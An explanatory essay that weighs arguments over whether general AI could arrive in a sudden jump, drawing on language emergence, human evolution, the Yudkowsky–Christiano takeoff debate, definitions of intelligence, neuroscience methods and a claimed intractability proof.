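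A lack of language can also affect how people understand each other. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* studied deaf adults who had grown up with only home signs, gestures they used with the hearing people around them. Watching others interact had not been enough to teach them that people can hold false beliefs. This seems to conflict with Penn and colleagues' point that some people with almost no grammar can reason about other people's thoughts. But people may need language to acquire this ability and still be able to use it later without language.

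Children can also create a language that nobody taught them. Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* reports that a school in the capital, Managua, had about 50 deaf pupils when it opened to the public in 1979 and 251 by 1983. The teachers concentrated on lip-reading in Spanish. According to *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil*, the children signed to each other on the school bus and in the playground, and gradually settled on a shared vocabulary.

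The first pupils produced only part of what is now Nicaraguan Sign Language. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* found that when they told stories, they mostly used separate signs to show whose point of view they had switched to, while the next group to join made more use of the space around the signer. *From Seed to System* (Kocab, Senghas and Pyers, 2022) compared three age groups of signers with hearing people to trace how facial expressions and body movements became part of the grammar of questions. Signers adopted an expression or movement, and later learners used it more systematically.

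Isolated home signers had the same kind of brain as the pupils in Managua but did not develop a full language, so a human brain is not enough by itself to produce one. The pupils also can't simply have copied their language from others, because nobody around them already used it. They needed human brains, each other and younger children to pass the language on to.

The case also makes more plausible Tattersall and colleagues' suggestion that people invented language long after their brains were capable of it. But the Nicaraguan children descended from many generations of language users and grew up among hearing people who gestured, so the first human language might have taken much longer to develop.

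### What a child inherits

A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so the child's rapid learning doesn't show that general intelligence can be produced quickly from scratch. Similarly, an acorn can become an oak within decades, but we can't infer from this how long oaks took to evolve.

The slow pace of childhood does not show that general intelligence first arose gradually, either. If a single mutation had greatly improved our ancestors' ability to learn, the first child to carry it would still have needed years to learn, and might have needed other people to learn from. A parent would have seen gradual progress even though the change in the brain was abrupt.

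Childhood counts against one argument that AI will arrive fully formed, which starts from E6, the claim that intelligence has a simple core. Even if a newborn already has the core learning method, it doesn't yet have most of the abilities that the method makes possible. A defender of E6 can reply that a machine might go through this development in days. Weaker versions of the AI would then exist, but perhaps too briefly for anyone to use them.

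## Whether the step from apes to humans predicts a jump in AI

An ape that grows up among people doesn't develop a human mind, so the brain it inherits must limit what it can learn from them. Yet that brain looks a lot like ours. Some people expect a jump in AI because of this contrast between a small difference in brains and an enormous difference in achievements. AI Impacts calls the argument "hominid variation", using an older word for hominins. Its premises spell out E2 to E5 as a comparison of humans with chimpanzees:

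- H1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. The human brain is three or four times as large, and some of its wiring is different.
- H2. Humans have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees because they are more intelligent.
- H3. The two lines separated only a few million years ago, which is a short time for evolution.
- H4. So somewhere between ape and human intelligence, a modest change in the design of a mind produces a very large change in results.
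- H5. AI developers will reach the same threshold, or one like it.

The strong version of the argument concludes that a jump in AI is likely, and the weak version concludes that one is possible. Both versions refer to a jump in results, because the brains themselves changed gradually, as the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges.

### How much a bigger brain explains

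The supplement emphasises brain size. Both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra part for engineering that would explain why only they have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore suggest that an AI model three or four times larger than today's might be enough to cross a similar threshold, though they add that it might not.

AI models have already grown far more than fourfold. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That is about five fourfold increases, yet in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares still thought that AI had not got "all the way". Fourfold increases didn't always have dramatic results in evolution either. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus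 monkeys, but the difference between them is nothing like the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Both facts are compatible with a threshold, since most increases wouldn't cross it. But they mean that we can't use the size of the human brain to predict which increase in an AI model's size would matter.

Yudkowsky had earlier put much less weight on brain size, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. Yudkowsky concludes that most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms, meaning the way it processes information. Comparisons between people also suggest that size matters less than other factors. Brain size has a correlation of about 0.3 with measured intelligence, which corresponds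 to 9% of the variation, and childhood nutrition may account for some of that.

Brains use a lot of energy, though, so they must have grown for some reason. Suppose a mutation lets the human brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and the energy should go to something else, such as the immune system. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may use so much more of it that their total spending on lighting rises.

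This is a reasonable argument that the benefits of intelligence didn't fall off sharply as hominins became cleverer. It isn't evidence of a leap, because steady benefits could also have favoured a larger brain. Yudkowsky accepts that very little can be inferred from it about quantities. Human brains have shrunk since the late Ice Age, so by the same reasoning the benefits may have levelled off recently.

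H4 requires that the change from ape to human brains was modest, but comparing brain sizes can't show this if wiring matters more than size. Yudkowsky thinks the change was modest for a separate reason. Suppose gene B is useful only to animals that already have gene A, and gene C only to those that have both. Selection can't favour B until A is common, or C until both are. A complicated new organ would need a long series of such steps, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. So human brains are probably ape brains with adjustments, even if selection for intelligence became far stronger along the way. There was still time for many adjustments, and nobody knows how many mattered.

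### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an influential objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He and Yudkowsky debated it at length online (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Natural selection favours traits that help individuals leave descendants in their current environment. Science and technology contribute almost nothing to that for a chimpanzee, and an animal that passes on its knowledge may gain little from doing so. There might therefore be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at technology or at accumulating culture, but that selection has never favoured. When the circumstances of some hominins changed and these skills began to help them leave descendants, the skills could improve quickly. This would look like a leap in technology, even if the ability to leave descendants had improved smoothly throughout.

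AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If a simple change would make a system much more useful, someone will probably make it as soon as it becomes possible, so easy improvements are unlikely to pile up. Christiano therefore expects an AI at a stage comparable to a chimpanzee's to be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions of units. A company that had always wanted to make a profit would have hired salespeople much earlier, and its sales would have grown with its products.

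AI Impacts similarly argues that evolution was selecting for something like short-term physical and social success, and that it is unclear whether humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier hominins. If selection had favoured human-like success all along, it might have produced a human-like but somewhat less capable creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

Christiano's alternative to a jump is still very fast. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He also gives about a one-third chance to the more sudden rise that Yudkowsky expects.

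### Why human abilities are so broad

In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky concedes that progress in generality should look at least somewhat different when developers are aiming for it. But he thinks the objection leaves the breadth of human ability unexplained. Selection shaped human brains for tasks like making handaxes, carrying water and outwitting other people. Understanding nuclear physics didn't help anyone's ancestors have more children, yet the same brains turned out to be capable of the chemistry, metallurgy and physics needed to build a reactor.

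Natural selection could not have added a separate set of genes for each of those fields, so Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change to an ape's mind can make it capable in many fields at once.

This is the best argument for H4. A change in selection can explain why a neglected skill improved quickly, but not why so many other skills came with it. But the argument gives little evidence of how steep the threshold was. People built reactors only after thousands of generations had added to what they knew, and the argument doesn't show how capable a slightly smaller change would have made them.

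Christiano also argues that if generality is very useful, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early. The first general AI would then be weaker than humans were when they became general. Yudkowsky calls this very plausible but doubts that it would prevent a jump, because developers might follow an exciting result by giving the system a hundred times as much computing power. The system might also already have abilities that no early human had, such as writing computer code.

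Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect weaker systems to come before AGI, so neither predicts that AGI will arrive fully formed in the strictest sense. They disagree about how useful those weaker systems will be. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but much less than 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and large gains in programming speed well before AI could transform everything else.

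### Ngo's two questions

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined Christiano's objection in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He reduced it to two questions and gave a rough probability that the answer to each is yes:

- Are there simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture? (50%)
- Will people continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems? (30%)

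Humans did evolve, so some series of changes must lead from apes to culture. The first question is whether an animal could have become much more cultural without first becoming more intelligent in other ways. Ngo considers three explanations for why no other species has advanced cultural skills, such as language and teaching:

| Main reason other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | Would steady selection for culture have made progress smoother? |
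|---|---|---|
| It isn't much use without better reasoning, memory and social skills | 40% | Probably not |
| It would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favour it | 45% | Yes |
| It is too complex to acquire without those other skills | 15% | Probably not |

The case for the first explanation rests on the threshold in copying, where slightly more accurate copying lets a group keep many more skills. A small improvement in memory could therefore make culture much more useful, even to a species that selection had been pushing towards culture all along. But some skills are easier to copy than others, so each might have its own threshold, and the total number of skills could still grow fairly smoothly.

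The second explanation fits Christiano's argument best. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, so the first animal with a talent for it gains little. Listeners also risk being deceived, and speakers may get nothing in return for sharing useful information. Ngo notes that other kinds of helpful behaviour have overcome such obstacles, often by starting among relatives. But he finds it plausible that chimpanzees could acquire useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection. Nobody has tried this, so his figures are guesses.

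The third explanation concerns language, which human infants learn remarkably easily. If their ability to learn it depends on other mental skills that evolved earlier, chimpanzees may have no quick way to acquire that ability.

The second question is whether AI developers might overlook or dismiss a simple improvement. Ngo's example is the decline of interest in neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limitations of simple networks. He also suspects that researchers who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. Today's researchers have the human example, but they know little about how human intelligence works.

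An overlooked idea can cause a larger jump if computing power grows before the idea is discovered. Suppose performance equals the square root of computing power under the old method and computing power itself under the new one, and computing power grows tenfold each year.

| Computing power when someone finds the new method | Old performance | New performance | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 2 years of past progress |
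| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 4 years of past progress |

A two-year delay has doubled the discontinuity. By contrast, a hand-written rule that saves a fixed amount of computation is valuable on a small computer but hardly matters on a large one, so discovering it causes a smaller jump as computing power grows. Ngo thinks that such ideas used to be typical of AI, and that ideas that make better use of growing computing power have become more common.

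One of Ngo's objections is that developers don't select directly for usefulness either. They train a model on something they can measure, such as predicting text, and hope that it picks up wider skills. This makes AI development more like evolution than Christiano's contrast suggests. But developers can test a finished model and discard it if it isn't useful, and Ngo grants that the problem had not yet affected progress across the whole field. People can also make up for what an AI lacks. A program that writes good first drafts is valuable even if it can't check them, whereas an animal has to find food, avoid predators and raise its young by itself. That should make AI's usefulness grow more smoothly than an animal's success does.

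Christiano's objection is strongest if the answer to both questions is yes. Ngo's figures would give this a probability of only 15% (50% × 30%) if the answers were independent, but they probably aren't. Even if the objection failed, that alone wouldn't make a jump likely. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very sudden rise, because his questions cover a small share of what matters.

### If culture made the difference

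Christiano's objection concerns how human abilities arose. One can also object to H2, which attributes human achievements to greater intelligence. If accumulated knowledge was the main cause, we can learn less from the contrast between apes and humans about what happens when a mind improves.

It is also weaker evidence about AI. Chimpanzees are poor at learning from others and have little knowledge to pass on. These limits reinforce each other, because being good at learning from others is of little use where there is little to learn, and knowledge can't build up where few can learn it. Once hominins escaped this trap, their skill at learning and their knowledge could grow together. Language models were never in this trap, because their developers trained them on an enormous amount of human writing from the beginning. Any improvement in their ability to use that writing was useful immediately.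 Since they already have access to human culture, they can't gain that access again.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* partly accepts this. It says that language and science may have been thresholds for humans but need not be thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both "from the get-go".

Yudkowsky had considered the objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which discusses gains that can happen only once. One reply is that humans may be only slightly past the threshold. People share knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, and every child has to learn it from scratch. AI systems could copy a complete skill from one to another, or make thousands of copies of their best researcher.

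A simple calculation shows both the strength and the limits of this reply. Suppose there are 100 million people, and each can draw on one lifetime of their own thinking plus some share of everyone else's.

| Share of others' thinking that each person can use | Lifetimes of thinking available to each |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | About 1 million |
| 100% | 100 million |

The first 1% multiplies the knowledge each person can draw on by a million, and the remaining 99% multiplies it by only another hundred. So the largest gain may already have happened, but a further hundredfold gain would still be large. Yudkowsky also points out that the printing press and the Industrial Revolution seem to have brought larger returns than speech or writing did. That is hard to explain if the first step in sharing knowledge was the one that mattered.

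Someone might also argue that generality is a threshold that humans have already crossed. People can understand ideas that chimpanzees apparently can't, such as the number thirty-seven, and perhaps a mind that can do this can in principle understand anything. Yudkowsky replies that many people try and fail to learn linear algebra. He adds that a patient person could simulate a great mathematician by following written rules with pencil and paper, and still not understand the mathematics. He thinks such a young species is unlikely to have passed every important threshold.

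These replies show that AI could still make large gains from better communication or greater generality, but not that the gains would be sudden. The cultural objection removes one reason to expect a jump, because AI can already draw on the culture that early humans had to build up.

### Pope on what each generation loses

The AI researcher Quintin Pope gives the most detailed version of the cultural objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in ability that some people expect during AI training.

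In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry over, and these change very slowly. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, in which time evolution makes one adjustment to the species. If culture saves even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution does.

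On this account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, but the improvements had limited effects while each generation's learning was lost. Once people could pass on a useful amount of what they learned, they could draw on a huge store of learning that would previously have been lost. This caused the leap, without a sudden improvement in any individual brain.

Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into a single large model, rather than training billions of separate models, deleting them all and then making one small change to the design. They do train each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so even a perfect way to reuse their training would save relatively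 little computing power.

Researchers have tried AI designs with an inner process that learns each task and an outer process that improves the inner one. In one design, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer process. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner process. Pope takes this as a sign that developers have no reason to recreate the billionfold imbalance in evolution.

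He compares the argument from evolution to a warning about a car maker whose vehicles sometimes exploded because the company had used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers learn almost nothing about their own cars from this. Likewise, if we know what caused the human leap and AI development lacks that cause, the human case is no reason to expect a leap in AI.

### What started culture?

Critics reply that something must have caused culture itself. Chimpanzees' knowledge is also lost when they die, and they have had as long as we have to find ways to preserve it. They even have some traditions. If only our ancestors began to accumulate large amounts of knowledge, something about their minds or their way of life must have changed first. Yudkowsky imagines a device that transfers skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, and thinks that even after a million years chimpanzees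 would probably still not understand linear algebra.

Pope's explanation is compatible with a change in the brain. He thinks brains improved gradually until our ancestors could pass on enough of what they learned to make a difference, and that the effect was large because so much learning had previously been lost. But this is also a threshold effect, so his explanation supports H4 while giving a reason to reject H5.

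The timing is harder for Pope to explain. If culture is 100,000 times as fast as evolution, human technology should have taken off soon after people began to build on each other's knowledge. But they had begun to do so at least 600,000 years ago, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Populations may have been too small and scattered for knowledge to build up, or brains may have kept changing in ways that don't show in skulls. Pope's estimate is also very rough, because one adjustment in a brain isn't comparable to one generation of natural selection, which can change the frequency of many genes at once.

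His claim that AI has no such waste is also open to some doubt, because a model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so what it works out in one conversation doesn't automatically improve the next. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that something might "click" once AI systems have better long-term memory and can keep learning. This could be a smaller version of the human leap, but it would match that leap only if models were learning vastly more in use than in training and then losing it.

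Pope doesn't rule out rapid AI progress by other means. AI systems may speed up AI research or look for the training data that would improve them most. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the start of human culture, because neither would suddenly make learning many thousands of times faster.

### How much the human case should change our expectations

Christiano observes that the more plausible his explanation is, the less we can learn about intelligence from the human case. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that intelligence has a threshold that would make AI jump. Assume that if there is a threshold, the rise of humans was certain to look as sudden as it did. If there isn't, it might still have looked that sudden, with probability p, because selection changed or culture took off. Learning about humans then multiplies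 the odds of a threshold by 1 ÷ p.

| p | Probability of a threshold, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 22% |

Yudkowsky would choose a low value of p. In the debate with Christiano, he says that theories which explain away the few awkward cases often don't deserve much initial trust. This is a fair objection to the explanation from changing selection pressures, since nobody has shown when they changed or by how much. It is less fair to the explanation from culture, because there is independent evidence that people depend on inherited knowledge, and the fastest changes in human behaviour came after brains had stopped growing. A p of 50% or more seems reasonable, and at 50% the human case raises the probability of a threshold without making it likely.

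The weak version of the argument is still reasonable. Humans show that gradual changes to a mind can eventually have enormous effects, and none of the objections proves that AI can't reach a similar threshold. But this evidence doesn't support the strong version. H4 is plausible, while H5 depends on whether AI development resembles human evolution in the respects that made the human rise so fast, and it differs in at least two of them, the aims of selection and access to culture.

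Even if the human timescale carried over directly to AI, the jump would not happen overnight. Astral Codex Ten compares the roughly seven million years since humans split from chimpanzees with 500 million years of animal evolution, and applies the same ratio to the history of AI since 1955, which gives about a year. The post calls this comparison very forced and advises against giving the chimpanzee analogy too much weight.

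## What is and is not understood about intelligence

We could learn more about AI from the human case if researchers knew what intelligence consists of. Premise I1 of the ignorance argument is that they don't, and it covers three gaps: researchers haven't agreed on a definition of intelligence, they haven't agreed on the mechanism behind it, and nobody can reliably predict what a new AI system will be able to do. A field can have one of these gaps without the others. For example, people used tables to predict the tides long before they knew what caused them, as an article from Radboud University points out.

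### Rival definitions

Legg and Hutter turned their definition, the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, into a formula. An agent's intelligence is the sum, over all environments that a computer could simulate, of

2^(−K) × V.

V is the agent's expected success in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. K also depends on which programming language is used.

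The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. He rejected skill itself as the measure because developers can raise it with more training data or hand-written rules. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 50 matches and the other after five million. The first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

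In *What is intelligence?*, Vastola (2025) imagines a book that lists the best response to every possible situation. Someone who followed it would get close to the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula. But the book never learns, so it has none of what Chollet measures. Vastola would call it intelligent, but adds that it couldn't fit inside the observable universe. Real minds have to work with limited memory, energy and information.

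In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that any single score for intelligence makes sense. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and prone to mistakes that few people would make. Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they think there is no neutral way to decide how much each goal and environment should count. Suppose system A scores 90 at writing and 30 at vision, while system B scores 50 and 60. A scores higher overall, 60 to 55, if the two skills count equally, but B scores higher, 56 to 54, if vision counts for 60%.

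This objection does not apply to every comparison, since a system that is better at everything scores higher under any weights. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) measures generality and capability separately instead of using a single score. It defines a system as general if it solves nearly everything up to some level of difficulty. In one example, two systems have the same average score. One is reliable on easy problems and poor on hard ones, while the other has mixed results at every level and fails every problem of one type. The reliable system is more general. On 25 letter-series puzzles, one person was more general than a computer program but less capable. These results depend on how one ranks difficulty, so some of the arbitrariness remains.

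The lack of a definition matters less than it might seem. Vastola reports an argument by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that the Wright brothers never needed to define flight. Between 1903 and 1905 their flights went from hundreds of feet to tens of miles, and anyone could see the improvement. The comparison slightly favors AI, because everyone agreed that distance and time in the air were good measures of progress in flight, and there is less agreement on how to measure progress in AI. Still, people who disagree over definitions can know something about what AI systems can do. Their disagreement mainly affects when they will say that AGI has arrived.

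### Three explanations of the g factor

The gap in knowledge about mechanisms is more serious. For example, psychologists still disagree about what causes the g factor, which Charles Spearman discovered more than a century ago.

Spearman thought one underlying quantity contributes to scores on every test. Godfrey Thomson replied that each test draws on many small mental processes, and scores correlate because the tests share some of them. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child with a good memory learns more words, for example, and a larger vocabulary makes new facts easier to remember.

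All three can produce exactly the same test results. Here is how each could give six tests a correlation of 0.3 with one another:

| Explanation | Where the correlation of 0.3 comes from | Effect of training one ability |
|---|---|---|
| One common cause | One quantity explains 30% of the variation in each test | None on the others, unless it raises the common quantity |
| Overlapping processes | Each test uses 300 of 1,000 independent processes, chosen at random, so two tests share about 90 | Helps tests that use the same processes |
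| Mutual help | Each ability gets a boost equal to about 8.5% of the level of each of the other five | Helps all the others |

A factor analysis would find the same g factor under each explanation, so only other kinds of evidence, such as training experiments or studies that follow children for years, can distinguish between them.

The choice between them matters for the existence argument. If one quantity lies behind every ability, improving it could improve everything at once. If the processes merely overlap, there may be no such quantity to improve. Mutual help allows for a threshold effect. In the simple version in the table, if each ability receives a share m of the level of each of the other five, all six settle at

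1 ÷ (1 − 5m)

times the level they would reach alone. That is 1.7 times at 8.5%, 4 times at 15% and 20 times at 19%. Nobody has measured m in a real brain, and real abilities have limits that this calculation ignores. But it shows that the same test scores are compatible with quite different answers to whether a small change could have large effects.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Neuroscientists hope to find the mechanism by recording more of what brains do. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether neuroscience's usual methods would work on something that people already understand. The test used the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that ran early home computers and game consoles. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped every connection, so the whole chip could be simulated. Jonas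 and Kording treated the chip as the animal and three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first describes disabling a chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start, much as neuroscientists study patients with brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and some of the remaining 385 were necessary for only one game. It would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is specific to that game, because these transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game happened to need.

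Other methods also produced results that looked meaningful. Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, as some neurons in the visual system do, though none of those examined had any direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain. A method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections but missed an obvious one. Another method, which summarises the activity of all the transistors as a few patterns, correctly picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but revealed little about how the chip computes.

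Engineering students learn how such a chip works in terms of parts like registers, which store numbers, and adders, which combine them. None of the methods recovered this description, even though Jonas and Kording could record everything and repeat any experiment.

Brain regions may be more specialised than the parts of a microprocessor. The simulation was also too slow to play the games, so the experiment covered only their startup. Jonas and Kording accept that simpler tasks, such as making the chip repeat one sum, would have told them more. But the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has only one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The result is good evidence that more data alone won't explain the brain.

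### Wiring maps of worms and flies

The chip's wiring map was enough to simulate it because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. How neurons respond is less well understood. The hermaphrodite roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped all their connections. According to the review *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, the map is still not enough to predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

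Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, found part of the reason. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals travelled differently from what models based on anatomy predicted, partly because some chemical signals bypass the synapses, the junctions shown on a wiring map. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of one such "wireless" system, a dense network in which several important hubs are neurons that researchers had hardly studied.

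Fly research has had more success. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* describes a simulation of a fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The simulation uses a very simple model of each neuron, the wiring between neurons, and the chemical that each neuron releases. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and are necessary for the fly to start feeding. It also made good predictions about how flies clean their antennae.

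Wiring maps can explain some behaviours well, especially where a particular sensation leads to a particular movement. But feeding and grooming are a long way from general intelligence. A map made at one moment also doesn't show how the connections change as an animal learns.

### Looking inside trained models

Researchers who study AI models have the advantages that Jonas and Kording had with their chip. They can read every weight, record all the activity and repeat any experiment. But they have no engineer's description of the parts, because nobody designed them.

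Researchers have still made real discoveries. Anthropic's 2025 research traced how Claude adds two numbers and found that the model chooses a rhyming word in advance, then writes a line of verse that leads to it. When the researchers suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a line that ended with a different rhyme. This is better evidence than most of what the chip study produced, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change before making it. But even for short prompts, the method captured only part of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to work out how the model had processed a few dozen words.

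Models may also use concepts that people don't have. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make an image-recognition program mislabel them. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, although critics took the mistakes as proof that the programs had learned nothing real. An explanation in familiar terms would leave those features out.

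There may be no short explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page in their book's online supplement, that one behaviour of a language model might come from machinery in a thousand different places. If so, researchers could correctly explain many individual answers and still have no general account of how the model works.

### Predicting what a new system will do

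Developers can predict some things about a model before they train it. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as computing power grows, by roughly 11% for each tenfold increase. Such a curve can be accurate without explaining why the error falls.

But a model's average error is a poor guide to whether it has any one skill. Suppose that a certain kind of reasoning matters for one word in 10,000, and that the model's error on those words is ten times its error on the rest. Learning to predict them perfectly would lower its average error by only about 0.1%. Someone could therefore forecast the average almost perfectly and still not know whether the model would have the skill.

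Tests of finished models have a similar limit. A person's score on an intelligence test helps to predict how well they will do at other tasks, but an AI model's abilities may not correlate in the same way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore argue that we can't conclude from a model's high IQ score that its abilities are human-like in general. They also argue that one ridiculous mistake doesn't show a lack of intelligence, since optical illusions fool everyone.

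### What is well understood

People understand some intelligent systems well. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was written by hand, so programmers can say what every part of it does. It searched through possible moves and used explicit rules to judge the resulting positions, but it could only play chess. More general systems tend to be less well understood.

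Computer scientists also have a precise theory of when learning is possible. Suppose there is a program of at most 1,000 bits that gives the right yes-or-no answer to every question of some kind. A learner looks at N random questions with their answers and finds any program of that length that gets them all right. Its program will, with 99% probability, be right at least 95% of the time on new questions if N is at least

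(ln(2¹⁰⁰¹) + ln 100) ÷ 0.05,

or about 14,000. This holds whatever the questions are about. But the formula doesn't explain how to find the program, and there are about 10³⁰¹ candidates. It also doesn't explain why very large neural networks do so well on new examples, which theorists still debate.

Yudkowsky and Soares add the theory of simplicity. The Solomonoff prior, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, measures a hypothesis by the length of the program needed to state it. Each extra bit halves the starting probability, so a hypothesis 10 bits longer than its rival ends up equally probable only if it makes the evidence 1,024 times as likely. "My neighbour is a witch; she did it" sounds simpler than the equations of electricity, but a program that described the witch's mind and powers would be enormous.

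Yudkowsky and Soares give this progress as one of four reasons to think that intelligence can be understood in principle. They also point to the poor record of people who declared things beyond understanding. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote approvingly of a "vital principle" in living things that went beyond physics and chemistry.

Another of their reasons is that intelligence is regular. Fire must have seemed mysterious to ancient people, but it burned in similar ways in many places, which suggested a common cause. Intelligence likewise appears in every human, and the same brains work in many unrelated fields.

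Human thought has regularities that science can't yet explain. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke, word for word, each time they meet a nurse. Their brains must be repeating nearly the same calculation, so it ought to be possible to find out what that calculation is.

These are good reasons to reject the idea that intelligence is permanently mysterious, but weaker reasons to expect a short explanation. A calculation can repeat reliably and still be very complicated, and evolution might have reached the same result in every human through many separate adjustments. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that ChatGPT could remain hard to understand after decades of study, but they expect the general principles to be easier, just as chemists understand fire without being able to predict the path of each ember.

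### Building without understanding

Intelligence can be built without a theory of how it works, so the gaps in our knowledge are not a reason to dismiss worries about a sudden AGI. Evolution produced intelligence without understanding anything. Developers of language models didn't have a theory of intelligence either. They knew a great deal about training networks, preparing data and running large numbers of chips, which helped them produce capable models but doesn't explain how those models work.

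Being able to build something also doesn't mean understanding it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) call the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it "makeism". They reject it partly because they think nobody can build a mind in practice. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but say they have proved that learning to reproduce it from data is intractable, meaning the time required grows unmanageably as situations become more complex.

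### The intractability proof

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She has to find a program within a fixed length limit that behaves somewhat like a human.

The standard is very low. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show any of 50 of them in a given situation, choosing at random succeeds 5% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than that, and her method can fail on most attempts as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

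The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of ones and zeros, each labeled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this task is intractable, on standard assumptions about computation.

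Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the method on them several times.
2. Test the resulting programs on new strings.
3. If the best one clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.

This would be a fast solution to a problem that has none, so Ingenia's method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims about the inevitable arrival of AGI are false, and that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy". They say that if a system seems very human-like, people haven't tested it critically enough.

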